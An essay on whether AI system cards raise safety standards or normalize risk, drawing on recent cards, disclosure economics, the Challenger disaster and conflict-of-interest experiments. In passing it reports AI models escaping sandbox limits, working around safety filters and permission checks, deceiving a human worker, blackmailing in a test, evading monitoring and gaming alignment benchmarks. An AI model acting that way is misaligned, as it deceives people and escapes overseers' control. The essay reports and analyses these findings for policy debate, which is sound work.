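# Does publishing known risks at launch raise safety standards or make the risk seem normal?

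## What AI firms disclose at launch, and what the dispute is about

A system card, which some firms call a model card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model. It covers the model's capabilities, test results, known risks and safeguards. System cards are the AI industry's main kind of launch disclosure, meaning a firm's own statement of a product's known risks, published when the firm releases or announces the product.

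These statements can be very frank. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, states that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. OpenAI released the model the same day, with stronger protections than before. The dispute is about whether such admissions make the whole industry more careful or get everyone used to the danger.

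### What a card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical example of what AI firms disclose at launch. It came out on September 1 and is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same model. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

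Much of the card measures the model against Anthropic's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which model capabilities require which safeguards, or forbid release. The rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs further safeguards. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon.

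To judge this, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. On an automated virology test, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies run. It met every criterion for one of ten pathogens.

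Anthropic concluded that it could not say with full confidence whether the model crosses the threshold, and decided to treat the model as if it does. (In the executive summary, the company is firmer and judges that the model has the capability.) That decision led to safeguards that include automated filters on conversations, access controls, payments to outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security against theft of the model. With these safeguards in place, Anthropic calls the residual risk of catastrophe "low, but still not negligible".

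Other chapters deal with the model's own conduct. Anthropic monitored internal use and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity testing.

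The next forty pages contain benchmark results, including new records on several outside tests and coding performance that matches or beats the previous model's at about half the cost per task. A buyer could use those pages as a brochure, and they are in the same document as the findings on weapons and misconduct.

### Who writes it, checks it and reads it

The developer writes the card and does most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, with some participation by outside testers, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Outside testers often work under tight limits. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined Astra and found capabilities that could help the model evade monitoring. But according to OpenAI's card, the institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of the model acting as an agent, and made no claim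 about how well people can monitor the model overall.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare the arrangement to companies "checking their own homework". They point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on confidential information. A reader with only the public documents often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. This complaint is about what outsiders can verify, so it would hold even if every card were honest.

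Firms also amend cards after launch. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the alignment chapter to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and two weeks later it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its April model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists corrections from the day after publication, including the removal of a quotation that came from a different model. It is good that firms make these corrections publicly, but they come after the product is already out.

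The length of the cards reduces the number of people who read them. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totalling roughly 476,000 words, and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. They also found the cards hard to compare, because developers run different tests, or the same test under different settings. OpenAI opens the Astra card with a seven-point summary, which it also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026). Most people who learn anything from a card probably learn it from a summary like that or from someone else's account.

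A few outsiders do read the cards closely. The blogger Stephen Turner set aside a weekend in November for the newest OpenAI card, and in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) worked through its biology pages test by test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews many cards at great length. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's decision on biological weapons for the successor model but asked what higher score would have changed it. He thought Anthropic had decided wrongly on another threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up research. One reason Anthropic gave in the 5.1 card for staying below that threshold was that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz noted that by November METR was estimating that research inside Anthropic was running about 1.9 times faster, and perhaps as much as three times. Without the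 card he would have had much less to argue with. Yet even Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarked that much of the material has to be there "in case something goes wrong", and that he did his best to skip it.

### From two pages to two hundred

This form of disclosure began on a much smaller scale. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers release each machine-learning model with a one- or two-page record of what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people, such as those defined by age, sex or skin type. Their examples were a model that detected smiling faces and one that scored comments for toxicity. They were concerned that someone would use a model where it worked badly.

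OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was one of the first system cards. It ran to some sixty pages, much of it about what people might do with a model that worked well. OpenAI had brought in more than fifty outside experts to probe for dangers such as help with weapons, and it printed answers from an early version beside those from the version it launched. OpenAI also warned in the card that racing between developers could lower safety standards and spread bad norms, which is the worry behind the present dispute.

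Later cards tied the disclosures to the firms' own thresholds. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025, OpenAI announced that it would treat the launch as "High" in biological and chemical capability and activate the matching safeguards. The format also became routine. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as in two earlier cards. Firms that had published little began to publish more. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

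Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to publish a transparency report with each new model. A system card can serve as that report.

### Shifting a norm and normalizing a risk

A safety norm is a standard of conduct that firms expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it, and are criticized for breaching. A launch disclosure has shifted a norm only if rivals then disclose more or do more for safety than they did before, and those that don't are criticized. If rivals copy the disclosure but nobody objects when one of them stops, they were following a trend rather than a norm. If critics complain but no firm changes, the critics want a norm that doesn't yet exist. A firm that publishes only the legal minimum in 2026 may just be obeying California law, so what firms do beyond that minimum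 is better evidence of a norm.

Normalization of risk is a rise in the level of risk that people accept without objection, caused by familiarity and not by new evidence of benefit or safety. Buyers may stop asking about a residual risk that hasn't changed, or a firm may drop a precaution against it. People may also accept a higher residual risk than before. The cause is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to check. Suppose a firm reports a "low but not negligible" risk of catastrophe in spring and again in autumn, and only the first report causes alarm. The calm may be sensible learning if the system was heavily used for those six months without harm. But if the only relevant change is that people have heard the phrase before, the risk has become normal.

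Anthropic raised its stated risk from "very low" to "low" and still released the model. That would be consistent with normalization, but the new model was also more capable, so customers got a benefit in return for the added risk. To count this as normalization, one would have to show that the company or its customers accepted more risk because they had become used to such admissions.

OpenAI's climb from "High" to "Critical" may have left the residual risk unchanged or even lower. Those labels describe what a model can do before safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards at the same time. When Mowshowitz wrote of modest gains on Anthropic's biology tests that "the frog continues to boil", he was describing a gradual rise in capability, which doesn't establish whether tolerance for residual risk is rising too.

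Disclosure can become standard practice while the risk being disclosed comes to seem normal. In a hypothetical industry of five firms, one firm publishes a card in the first year and admits to a one in ten thousand residual risk of catastrophe, which causes an outcry. Three years later all five publish cards, and a firm that is a week late gets bad press. Each now admits to a risk of one in a thousand. Nobody protests, though the models are no more useful than before and nobody has learned anything reassuring. The standard for disclosure and the accepted risk have both risen, perhaps through the same mechanism, since people stop reading a form that everyone fills in. Counting cards would detect only the rise in disclosure.

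### Who responds, and how

Four audiences can respond to a card. Users decide whether to adopt a model and how carefully to use it. Rival firms decide whether to match the disclosure or the safeguards behind it. Putting a risk in writing may prompt the disclosing firm's own staff to reduce it, or may make them feel they have done their duty. Regulators can demand changes, punish false statements or take no action.

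Three positions have formed on what these audiences do:

- Disclosure raises standards, because candour gives rivals something to match and gives critics something to hold firms to.
- Disclosure makes the risk seem acceptable, because repeated warnings dull the reaction to danger while advertising how powerful the product is.
- Disclosure matters only where someone who learns of the risk has the power and the motive to act on it.

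The first two cannot both be right about the same audience and risk, but each could be right about a different audience or risk. For example, rivals might copy a firm that discloses its risks, while its users come to treat those risks as normal.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Even a clear change in behaviour after a disclosure would not show that the disclosure caused it, partly because there are few firms to compare. Free Systems' *Model Cards* indexes 28 models released between April 2025 and September 2026 by nine developers, and 16 of those models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The firms also watch one another closely, so none can serve as an unaffected comparison group.

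The models, meanwhile, keep changing. Nine of the models in the index are OpenAI's, roughly one every two months. In September OpenAI judged that Astra fell short of its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Eleven weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), it placed the next Astra in that tier. If the public reacts differently to the second card, that may be because the model changed. OpenAI also cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones, because the policies, graders and test sets change. That makes it hard to tell whether two cards describe the same residual risk.

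The main difficulty is that no one can observe the same launch without its card. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, restricted its use inside the company and paused work that did not comply with the new rules. OpenAI says it took these steps because an incident involving the software platform Hugging Face had exposed weak points in how it trains and tests models, and because it had found that Astra might reach the "Critical" level. Knowing that it would soon have to describe its precautions in public may also have influenced the company, but no one could tell that from the card. Firms also choose how much to disclose, and a company that takes safety seriously is likely to write a fuller card and build better safeguards, without either causing the other.

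The effects of disclosure are easier to study for drug labels and software flaws than for AI, because researchers have comparison groups. Regulators add new warnings to some drugs and not others, on known dates, and software makers handle thousands of flaws. The results apply to AI to the extent that a doctor reading a label, or a software maker facing a deadline, is in the same position as the people who read a system card.

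## The case that disclosure raises safety standards

The case for system cards is that once a firm publishes its assessment of a risk, outsiders can dispute the evidence, copy the precautions or turn either into a rule. They can do none of this while the assessment stays private. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues: "We can't develop safety standards if we have to rely on opaque judgment." She wrote this in September, after incidents of misaligned behaviour had led both OpenAI and Anthropic to report slowing some of their training. Many people wanted outside bodies to verify promises of that kind. Cotra feared this was premature, because firms had not yet made claims that anyone could cleanly check.

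### How a published claim could make a product safer

Suppose a firm states in its system card that its filters stop 99% of requests for help with weapons, and a tester then gets past them one time in ten. Because the firm published the figure, the tester has shown that the claim is wrong as well as that the filters are weak. The firm then has to fix the filters, correct the figure or accept the criticism. The more important effect comes before the next launch, when the staff who must defend the new figure have a reason to ask for better filters first. This effect is the hardest to document because outsiders rarely see those discussions.

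In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it had made the model less effective at helping people build frontier language models. A reader, Jonathon Ready, noticed the passage, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) brought it to a wider audience in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Critics could attack the policy because Anthropic had disclosed it. As Willison's title suggests, a user who got a worse answer would not have known why.

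In *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, Samadi describes how publication turns a benchmark score into a claim about capability and a safeguard into part of the firm's justification for release. If the safeguard later fails, the firm loses that part of its justification. But Samadi points out that the firm still controls the system card, and that whether scrutiny has consequences depends on outside audits and enforceable rules.

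Cards also let outsiders compare firms. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre on AI security, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre judged how open and checkable the firms' reporting is, and did not try to rank the models. Ranking them would be much harder. Campsie and colleagues note that scores on several familiar benchmarks are now so close to the top that small differences are hard to interpret. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), of the software company Red Hat, warn that the lack of a common structure confuses companies choosing between systems. They want every card to contain the same minimum fields. For now, comparison probably pushes firms towards fuller reports more than towards safer models.

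Even so, comparison may explain how model cards became common. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) attributes their spread to competition. (Margaret Mitchell proposed model cards in 2019, and Vinay Rao, a co-author, used to run Anthropic's safeguards team.) According to the paper, hundreds of models were competing for the same software developers, who needed reliable information to choose between similar products. Developers came to trust the suppliers who provided it and passed over the others. Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, now hosts more than two million, and the paper reports that most have some documentation. In 2025, however, Sidhpurwala and colleagues had described the documentation as incomplete for over half of the library.

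Third, disclosure helps the firm's rivals. Testing for danger is open-ended, and a firm cannot test for a failure it hasn't thought of. Any developer that reads about Anthropic's DNA-screening test can run the same test on its own model, and can no longer say that the danger had not occurred to it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would go further and give each known hazard a public identification number, as the security industry does with software flaws. Two firms could then tell when they had the same problem, and customers could see which of them had fixed it.

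Finally, a voluntary disclosure format gives legislators a starting point for a mandatory one. They have to decide what firms should report, and they will face objections that the work is too expensive or would give away secrets. Existing model cards resolve much of this, because they show what firms have already been able to report. Firms that already publish also have less to lose from a rule, and may welcome one that binds rivals that disclose less. François and colleagues describe model cards as moving from a research proposal to an industry norm, with the EU's AI Act now writing similar requirements into law. California has done the same in SB 53. But because firms designed the format, a law modelled on it may require only what they were already comfortable publishing.

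### Why silence should unravel

All of this depends on firms publishing. Some economists have argued that most will, even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises it. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience then infers that any firm still silent has worse news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, to avoid being lumped in with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to the third firm and so on down the line, a process economists call unraveling.

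In a simple example, many firms have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own score but the audience doesn't, so the audience values each silent firm at the average of all the silent ones. A firm that discloses is valued at its true score but pays 10 for testing, writing and legal review.

If every firm is silent, the audience values each at 50. A firm scoring 70 would get 60 by disclosing, so it discloses, as does every other firm above 60. That changes what silence means for the rest:

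| Scores of the silent firms | Value of a silent firm | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | those above 60 |
| 0 to 60 | 30 | those above 40 |
| 0 to 40 | 20 | those above 30 |
| 0 to 30 | 15 | those above 25 |

The steps get smaller and the process stops at 20. To find that point directly, let *x* be the score of a firm that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, it gets *x* − 10. If it stays silent, it gets *x*/2, the average score of the silent firms, which range from 0 to *x*. Setting *x* − 10 = *x*/2 gives *x* = 20. Four in five firms score above 20 and disclose. The remaining fifth stay silent, and the audience values them at 10 each.

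In this example, the cut-off for disclosing is always twice the cost, so when disclosure is free, every firm but the worst discloses. At a cost of 30, only firms above 60 do, and at 50 none do.

Unraveling gives firms a reason to become safer as well as to reveal how safe they are. A silent firm that improves from 40 to 50 gains almost nothing, because the audience judges all silent firms by their average, while a firm that discloses is rewarded for the full ten points.

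### Whether the premises hold for AI

The argument assumes that firms can stay silent but cannot lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that Grossman and Milgrom's result requires anti-fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. If a firm that scored 15 could print 90 in its card, no one could rely on the card.

AI firms meet this condition only in part. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark or try to break the filters, so a firm that inflates those results risks being caught. But customers cannot check how often a model misbehaved inside the company. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, writes that outsiders cannot even confirm that the system a lab tested is the one they are using, or that the record of the test is complete. Tang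 adds that makers of proprietary operating systems solve a similar problem with reproducible builds, in which every component carries a digital fingerprint.

Firms have begun to let some outsiders assess their systems from inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors publish their own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays. This makes it possible to check more of OpenAI's statements, but readers still have to trust the assessors and accept the redactions.

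The audience must also know that the firm has the information. Otherwise a firm with bad results can pass for one that never ran the test. Suppose half the firms in the example have never tested their products, outsiders cannot tell which half, and disclosure is free. The untested firms are average as a group, so their presence raises outsiders' estimate of any silent firm. Every tested firm scoring below about 41 then does better by staying silent, whereas almost all of them would have disclosed if there were no untested firms. A firm that expects bad results also has a reason not to test.

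This is no great obstacle for some risks. The leading developers all test whether their models help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a large firm that published nothing on either would look as if it were hiding something. Unraveling is weakest for the risk that many safety researchers fear most, which is people losing control of AI. Cotra argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Firms do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. A firm can't publish a measurement it doesn't have, so the audience can infer very little from its silence.

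Lastly, the audience has to penalise silence. A buyer who cares only about price and coding ability won't penalise a firm for leaving out a chapter on biology. Readers of a card also want different things. In the worked example every reader prefers a higher score, but a model that is very good at finding security flaws will attract a company that wants to test its own defences and alarm a legislator. *Silence is Safest* finds that a firm that does not know what its audience wants may do best to keep quiet. That suggests firms will be more willing to publish how well their safeguards work, which everyone likes to hear, than how dangerous the model would be without them.

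### The candid firm's headlines

An obvious objection to the idea that audiences punish silence is that they seem to punish candour instead. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it reported in the card that the model had resorted to what it called "opportunistic blackmail" in a test. Belshaw, in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, took this as a sign that developers barely understand how their systems work. The reaction was natural, but it fell on the firm that had run the test and published the result. If a rival's model would have behaved just as badly but the rival had never tested for it, journalists would have had little to report.

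In the example, bad press would count as an extra cost of disclosure. If it raises the cost from 10 to 30, the share of firms that disclose falls from 80% to 40%. Real bad press may do more damage than that, because it most hurts the firm that searched most thoroughly for problems, which could well be one of the safer ones.

Defenders of disclosure have a good reply, but it depends on critics also questioning a firm's rivals when they attack the firm over an admission. If one company admits to a mistake in training, a reviewer can add that another has not said whether it made the same mistake, and that its model may be more dangerous. A firm should never face more hostility for publishing a sloppy card than for publishing none. When reviewers stick to this, firms that disclose nothing also get bad press, so they have less to gain by hiding. A legal duty to publish would have a similar effect,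 since firms that disclose would no longer be compared with firms that don't.

This seems right as advice but is less convincing as a description of how people behave. Reviewers who read cards for a living may remember to ask about the firm that disclosed nothing, but most people learn of an admission from a headline about a single company. The objection is a reason to expect fewer disclosures than the simple model predicts. It would defeat the argument only if bad press harmed a firm more than its audience's trust could benefit it.

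### A card for a child-safety tool

The market for image classifiers, models that estimate whether a picture is child sexual abuse material, shows both how unraveling can fail and what a single disclosure can do. Online platforms use these classifiers to find abuse images that no one has identified before. François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial products of this kind in April 2026, and two of them, from Google and the nonprofit Thorn, dominated the market. None came with a model card. Buyers were few and found it expensive to switch, so they could not punish a supplier for failing to provide one.

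The suppliers had another reason to stay quiet. François and colleagues describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to publish imperfect results before its competitors do. They warn that if every company waits for the others, the result is "permanent silence". Unraveling starts when the best firm discloses its results, but without a shared test, these firms could not know which of them was best. Building such a test is unusually difficult because possessing the test images is illegal in most places.

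OpenAI published its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) on November 16, alongside a new classifier that it offers free to vetted organisations. Giving the tool away may have made it easier to be candid, since OpenAI had no sales to lose from it. Some of the results were favourable. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so human reviewers would see roughly half as many images for each case they found.

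Other results were much less favorable. In the test data, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images in which the child was labeled as Black, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The miss rate for the Black group, nearly 39%, was therefore about two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. OpenAI also reported weaker performance on images of the youngest children and said that it had not tested the tool on video.

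A safety team can use these facts to send the kinds of image that the classifier handles badly to human reviewers, or to add a second tool to cover them. It can also plan how many reviewers it needs, which is hard because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common abuse images are. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. In a test set where half the images are abusive, about 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where one upload in a thousand is abusive, only about 8% are correct, because innocent images far outnumber abusive ones. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, praises OpenAI for explaining this difference between test results and real traffic.

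Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card also shows researchers and funders where improvement is most needed. They want OpenAI to investigate the racial gap and show progress on it, and they want every other supplier to look for the same gap in its own product. They also argue that greater transparency has already reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. In response to the complaint about headlines, they write that fear of criticism and liability has kept companies quiet, but that hiding a failure doesn't make it go away. OpenAI's gap looks terrible, but nobody can say whether other developers' products do better or worse, because those developers publish no cards.

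These sources are sympathetic. ROOST was OpenAI's launch partner, and its founding president, Camille François, co-wrote both essays calling for such cards. Their account of what a safety team can do with the figures is still credible, because it follows from the figures themselves. The hope that other suppliers will now publish is unproven, since three weeks is too short a time to judge it.

Another worry was that publishing a detection tool's weak spots would help abusers evade it. François and colleagues reply that determined abusers find the weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should layer their defences so that beating one tool isn't enough. The most capable offenders may indeed find the weaknesses themselves, but casual ones might never learn which images slip through without the disclosure.

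ROOST's free review tool, Coop, makes missing disclosures more visible. It connects to classifiers from several suppliers and has a place for a model card beside each classifier. If the supplier hasn't written a card, the safety team sees empty fields.

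## The case that disclosure makes the risk seem acceptable

A safety team that finds a completed model card in Coop may plan around the tool's weak spots, but it may also assume that somebody has already dealt with them. Critics who say that launch disclosure makes risks seem acceptable fear this false comfort. They make four separate claims: people stop reacting to a danger they have read about many times, a firm feels freer to take a risk once it has disclosed it, a warning may shift the blame for any harm onto the user who received it, and a frightening system card may be good advertising because it suggests a powerful product.

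### How NASA got used to a flaw it had written down

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known case of people growing used to a documented danger. The shuttle broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber seals, called O-rings, were supposed to close each joint, and NASA had known for years that they didn't always work as designed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described how the agency came to accept this.

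In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure, though it was designed to close. NASA engineers objected in a series of memos, but nobody changed the design. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring it should never have touched. A year later, managers accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup and reclassified the joint accordingly. The new entry in NASA's list of critical parts listed the effect of failure as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew". It also gave a rationale for keeping the design, and in March 1983 NASA waived its own requirement for a backup.

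Then the damage became common. After a flight in February 1984 returned with burned rings, the contractor, Morton Thiokol, calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held. NASA approved the next flight on the basis of that 0.005-inch margin. In July 1985, after a backup ring had eroded too, the agency placed a formal constraint on further launches, but the booster project's manager regularly waived it. The night before the last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, managers overruled them and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

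The sociologist Diane Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find that NASA managers had broken the rules, but found that they had followed them. She called what had happened the "normalization of deviance". Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount the danger signs. Some signs were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by a clean one and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually the damage was so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Nobody hid the flaw, and NASA had a formal review, open to all, for challenging the engineers' assessments. But the reviewers depended on the project's own staff for information and kept approving flights.

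Each safe return looked like evidence that the shuttle was safe, but the evidence was weak. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. If the chance of disaster had been 3% on every flight, the agency would still have had a nearly 50% chance of completing all 24 safely (0.97^24 ≈ 0.48). AI developers face the same problem with rare catastrophes, because six months without one after a launch is little evidence against a one-in-a-thousand risk.

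System cards, like NASA's list, name a hazard and give reasons for going ahead anyway. They also tend to compare each model with its predecessor. If a new model only has to look acceptable beside the last one, the accepted risk can rise a long way without anyone deciding that it should.

But Challenger doesn't show that publishing a risk makes people accept it. The list was an engineering record, and NASA's staff would probably have got used to burned rings whether or not outsiders read it. A defender of disclosure could argue that independent engineers with the flight records might have objected sooner. That defender would have more trouble explaining the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. By then the commission had published the whole history of Challenger and NASA had reorganized its safety offices, but the agency had again lived for years with the problem that destroyed the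 shuttle, foam breaking off the fuel tank. Vaughan puts much of the blame on budget and schedule pressures, which the publicity had not removed.

### Advisers who owned up and then exaggerated

Moral licensing means feeling freer to act badly after doing something creditable. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, looked for it in people who disclose a conflict of interest. They had 147 students play a guessing game with six jars of coins. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to the estimators.

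Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed too high. For some of the second group, the experimenters printed a notice of the conflict of interest in large type under the advice. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, according to Cain's doctoral thesis, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
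|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse by $4, and the estimators allowed for less than $2.50 of that. Their guesses were further from the truth than those of estimators who knew nothing about the conflict. (Their average guess looks almost perfect, but only because guesses that were far too high cancelled out guesses that were far too low.)

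Students generally undervalued the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who were paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 when their conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had to write out an admission of it by hand.

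Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations, which could both be true. Advisers may have felt free to give biased advice because the estimator had received fair warning. They may also have expected the estimator to discount their advice and raised the figure to compensate, which the researchers call strategic exaggeration.

Later experiments were more favourable to disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, Church and Kuang found the same when the audience could punish bad advice, and Sah found it where professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Real advisers are more often biased without knowing it, and are hard to prove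 wrong. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again with advisers who had reputations at stake, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse.

AI firms fall somewhere between these experiments. They have reputations, and rivals and reviewers watch them closely. But nobody knows the true probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe, so a firm that convinces itself the probability is low is in much the same position as an adviser whose estimate of what is in the jar will never be checked.

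Research on moral licensing has had trouble with replication. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), which pools 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, offers an explanation. After a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect was about half a standard deviation when someone was watching the participants and roughly zero when nobody was. That suggests people use a good deed to excuse themselves to others more than to their own consciences. Publishing a system card is a very public good deed, so licensing could apply. Still, generalizing from students to companies is a big step, and the advisers were disclosing a motive, whereas an AI firm is disclosing a danger in its product.

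### Blaming the person who received the warning

A firm might benefit from a warning even if it still takes every precaution it would have taken without one, if people then blame the user when something goes wrong. From the adviser's side, Cain and Banker describe how a doctor who has disclosed a conflict may feel less obliged to protect patients who can now protect themselves. An AI developer could similarly reason that a customer who relied on its model knew what might happen, because the model's card stated that it sometimes misleads people.

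This is unfair when the warning doesn't enable the customer to avoid the harm, which is often the case. In another experiment in Cain's thesis, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Likewise, a user who knows that a model is less honest under pressure still can't tell which of its answers to distrust.

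Shifting the blame is even harder to justify when the victim isn't the user. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients didn't choose to use the model, and most will never have heard of its model card.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when advice is given face to face, people who learn of the adviser's conflict of interest can feel pressure to follow the advice anyway, so as not to seem distrustful. The pressure eases when they can decide in private. This problem probably matters less for AI, since most people can ignore a chatbot without embarrassment.

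Cain and Banker think the most consequential danger of disclosure may be that it replaces efforts to remove the conflict of interest. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that policies on conflicts of interest differ widely but all include disclosure. It is cheap and lets everyone involved carry on as before. The equivalent in AI would be a firm that lists the same weakness in the card for each new model because that costs less than fixing it.

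### Mythos Preview and the charge of fear-based marketing

The claim that frightening disclosures are advertising is older than system cards, but the GPT-4 card of 2023 gave critics a good example. OpenAI reported in it that the model had persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, by pretending to be a person with impaired vision. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* supplies what the card left out. Researchers had instructed the model to hire a worker, given it an account and a false name, and nudged it when it lost track. The essay compares cards to the side effects listed in a drug commercial, except that AI firms volunteer theirs, and suggests the reason is that this is "the best advertising money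 can't buy". (California has since made part of this disclosure compulsory, so the point about volunteering is weaker than it was.)

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's messaging "fear-based marketing". On April 10, All-In (2026), a podcast co-hosted by the investor David Sacks, billed its segment on the decision as "serious or marketing stunt?"

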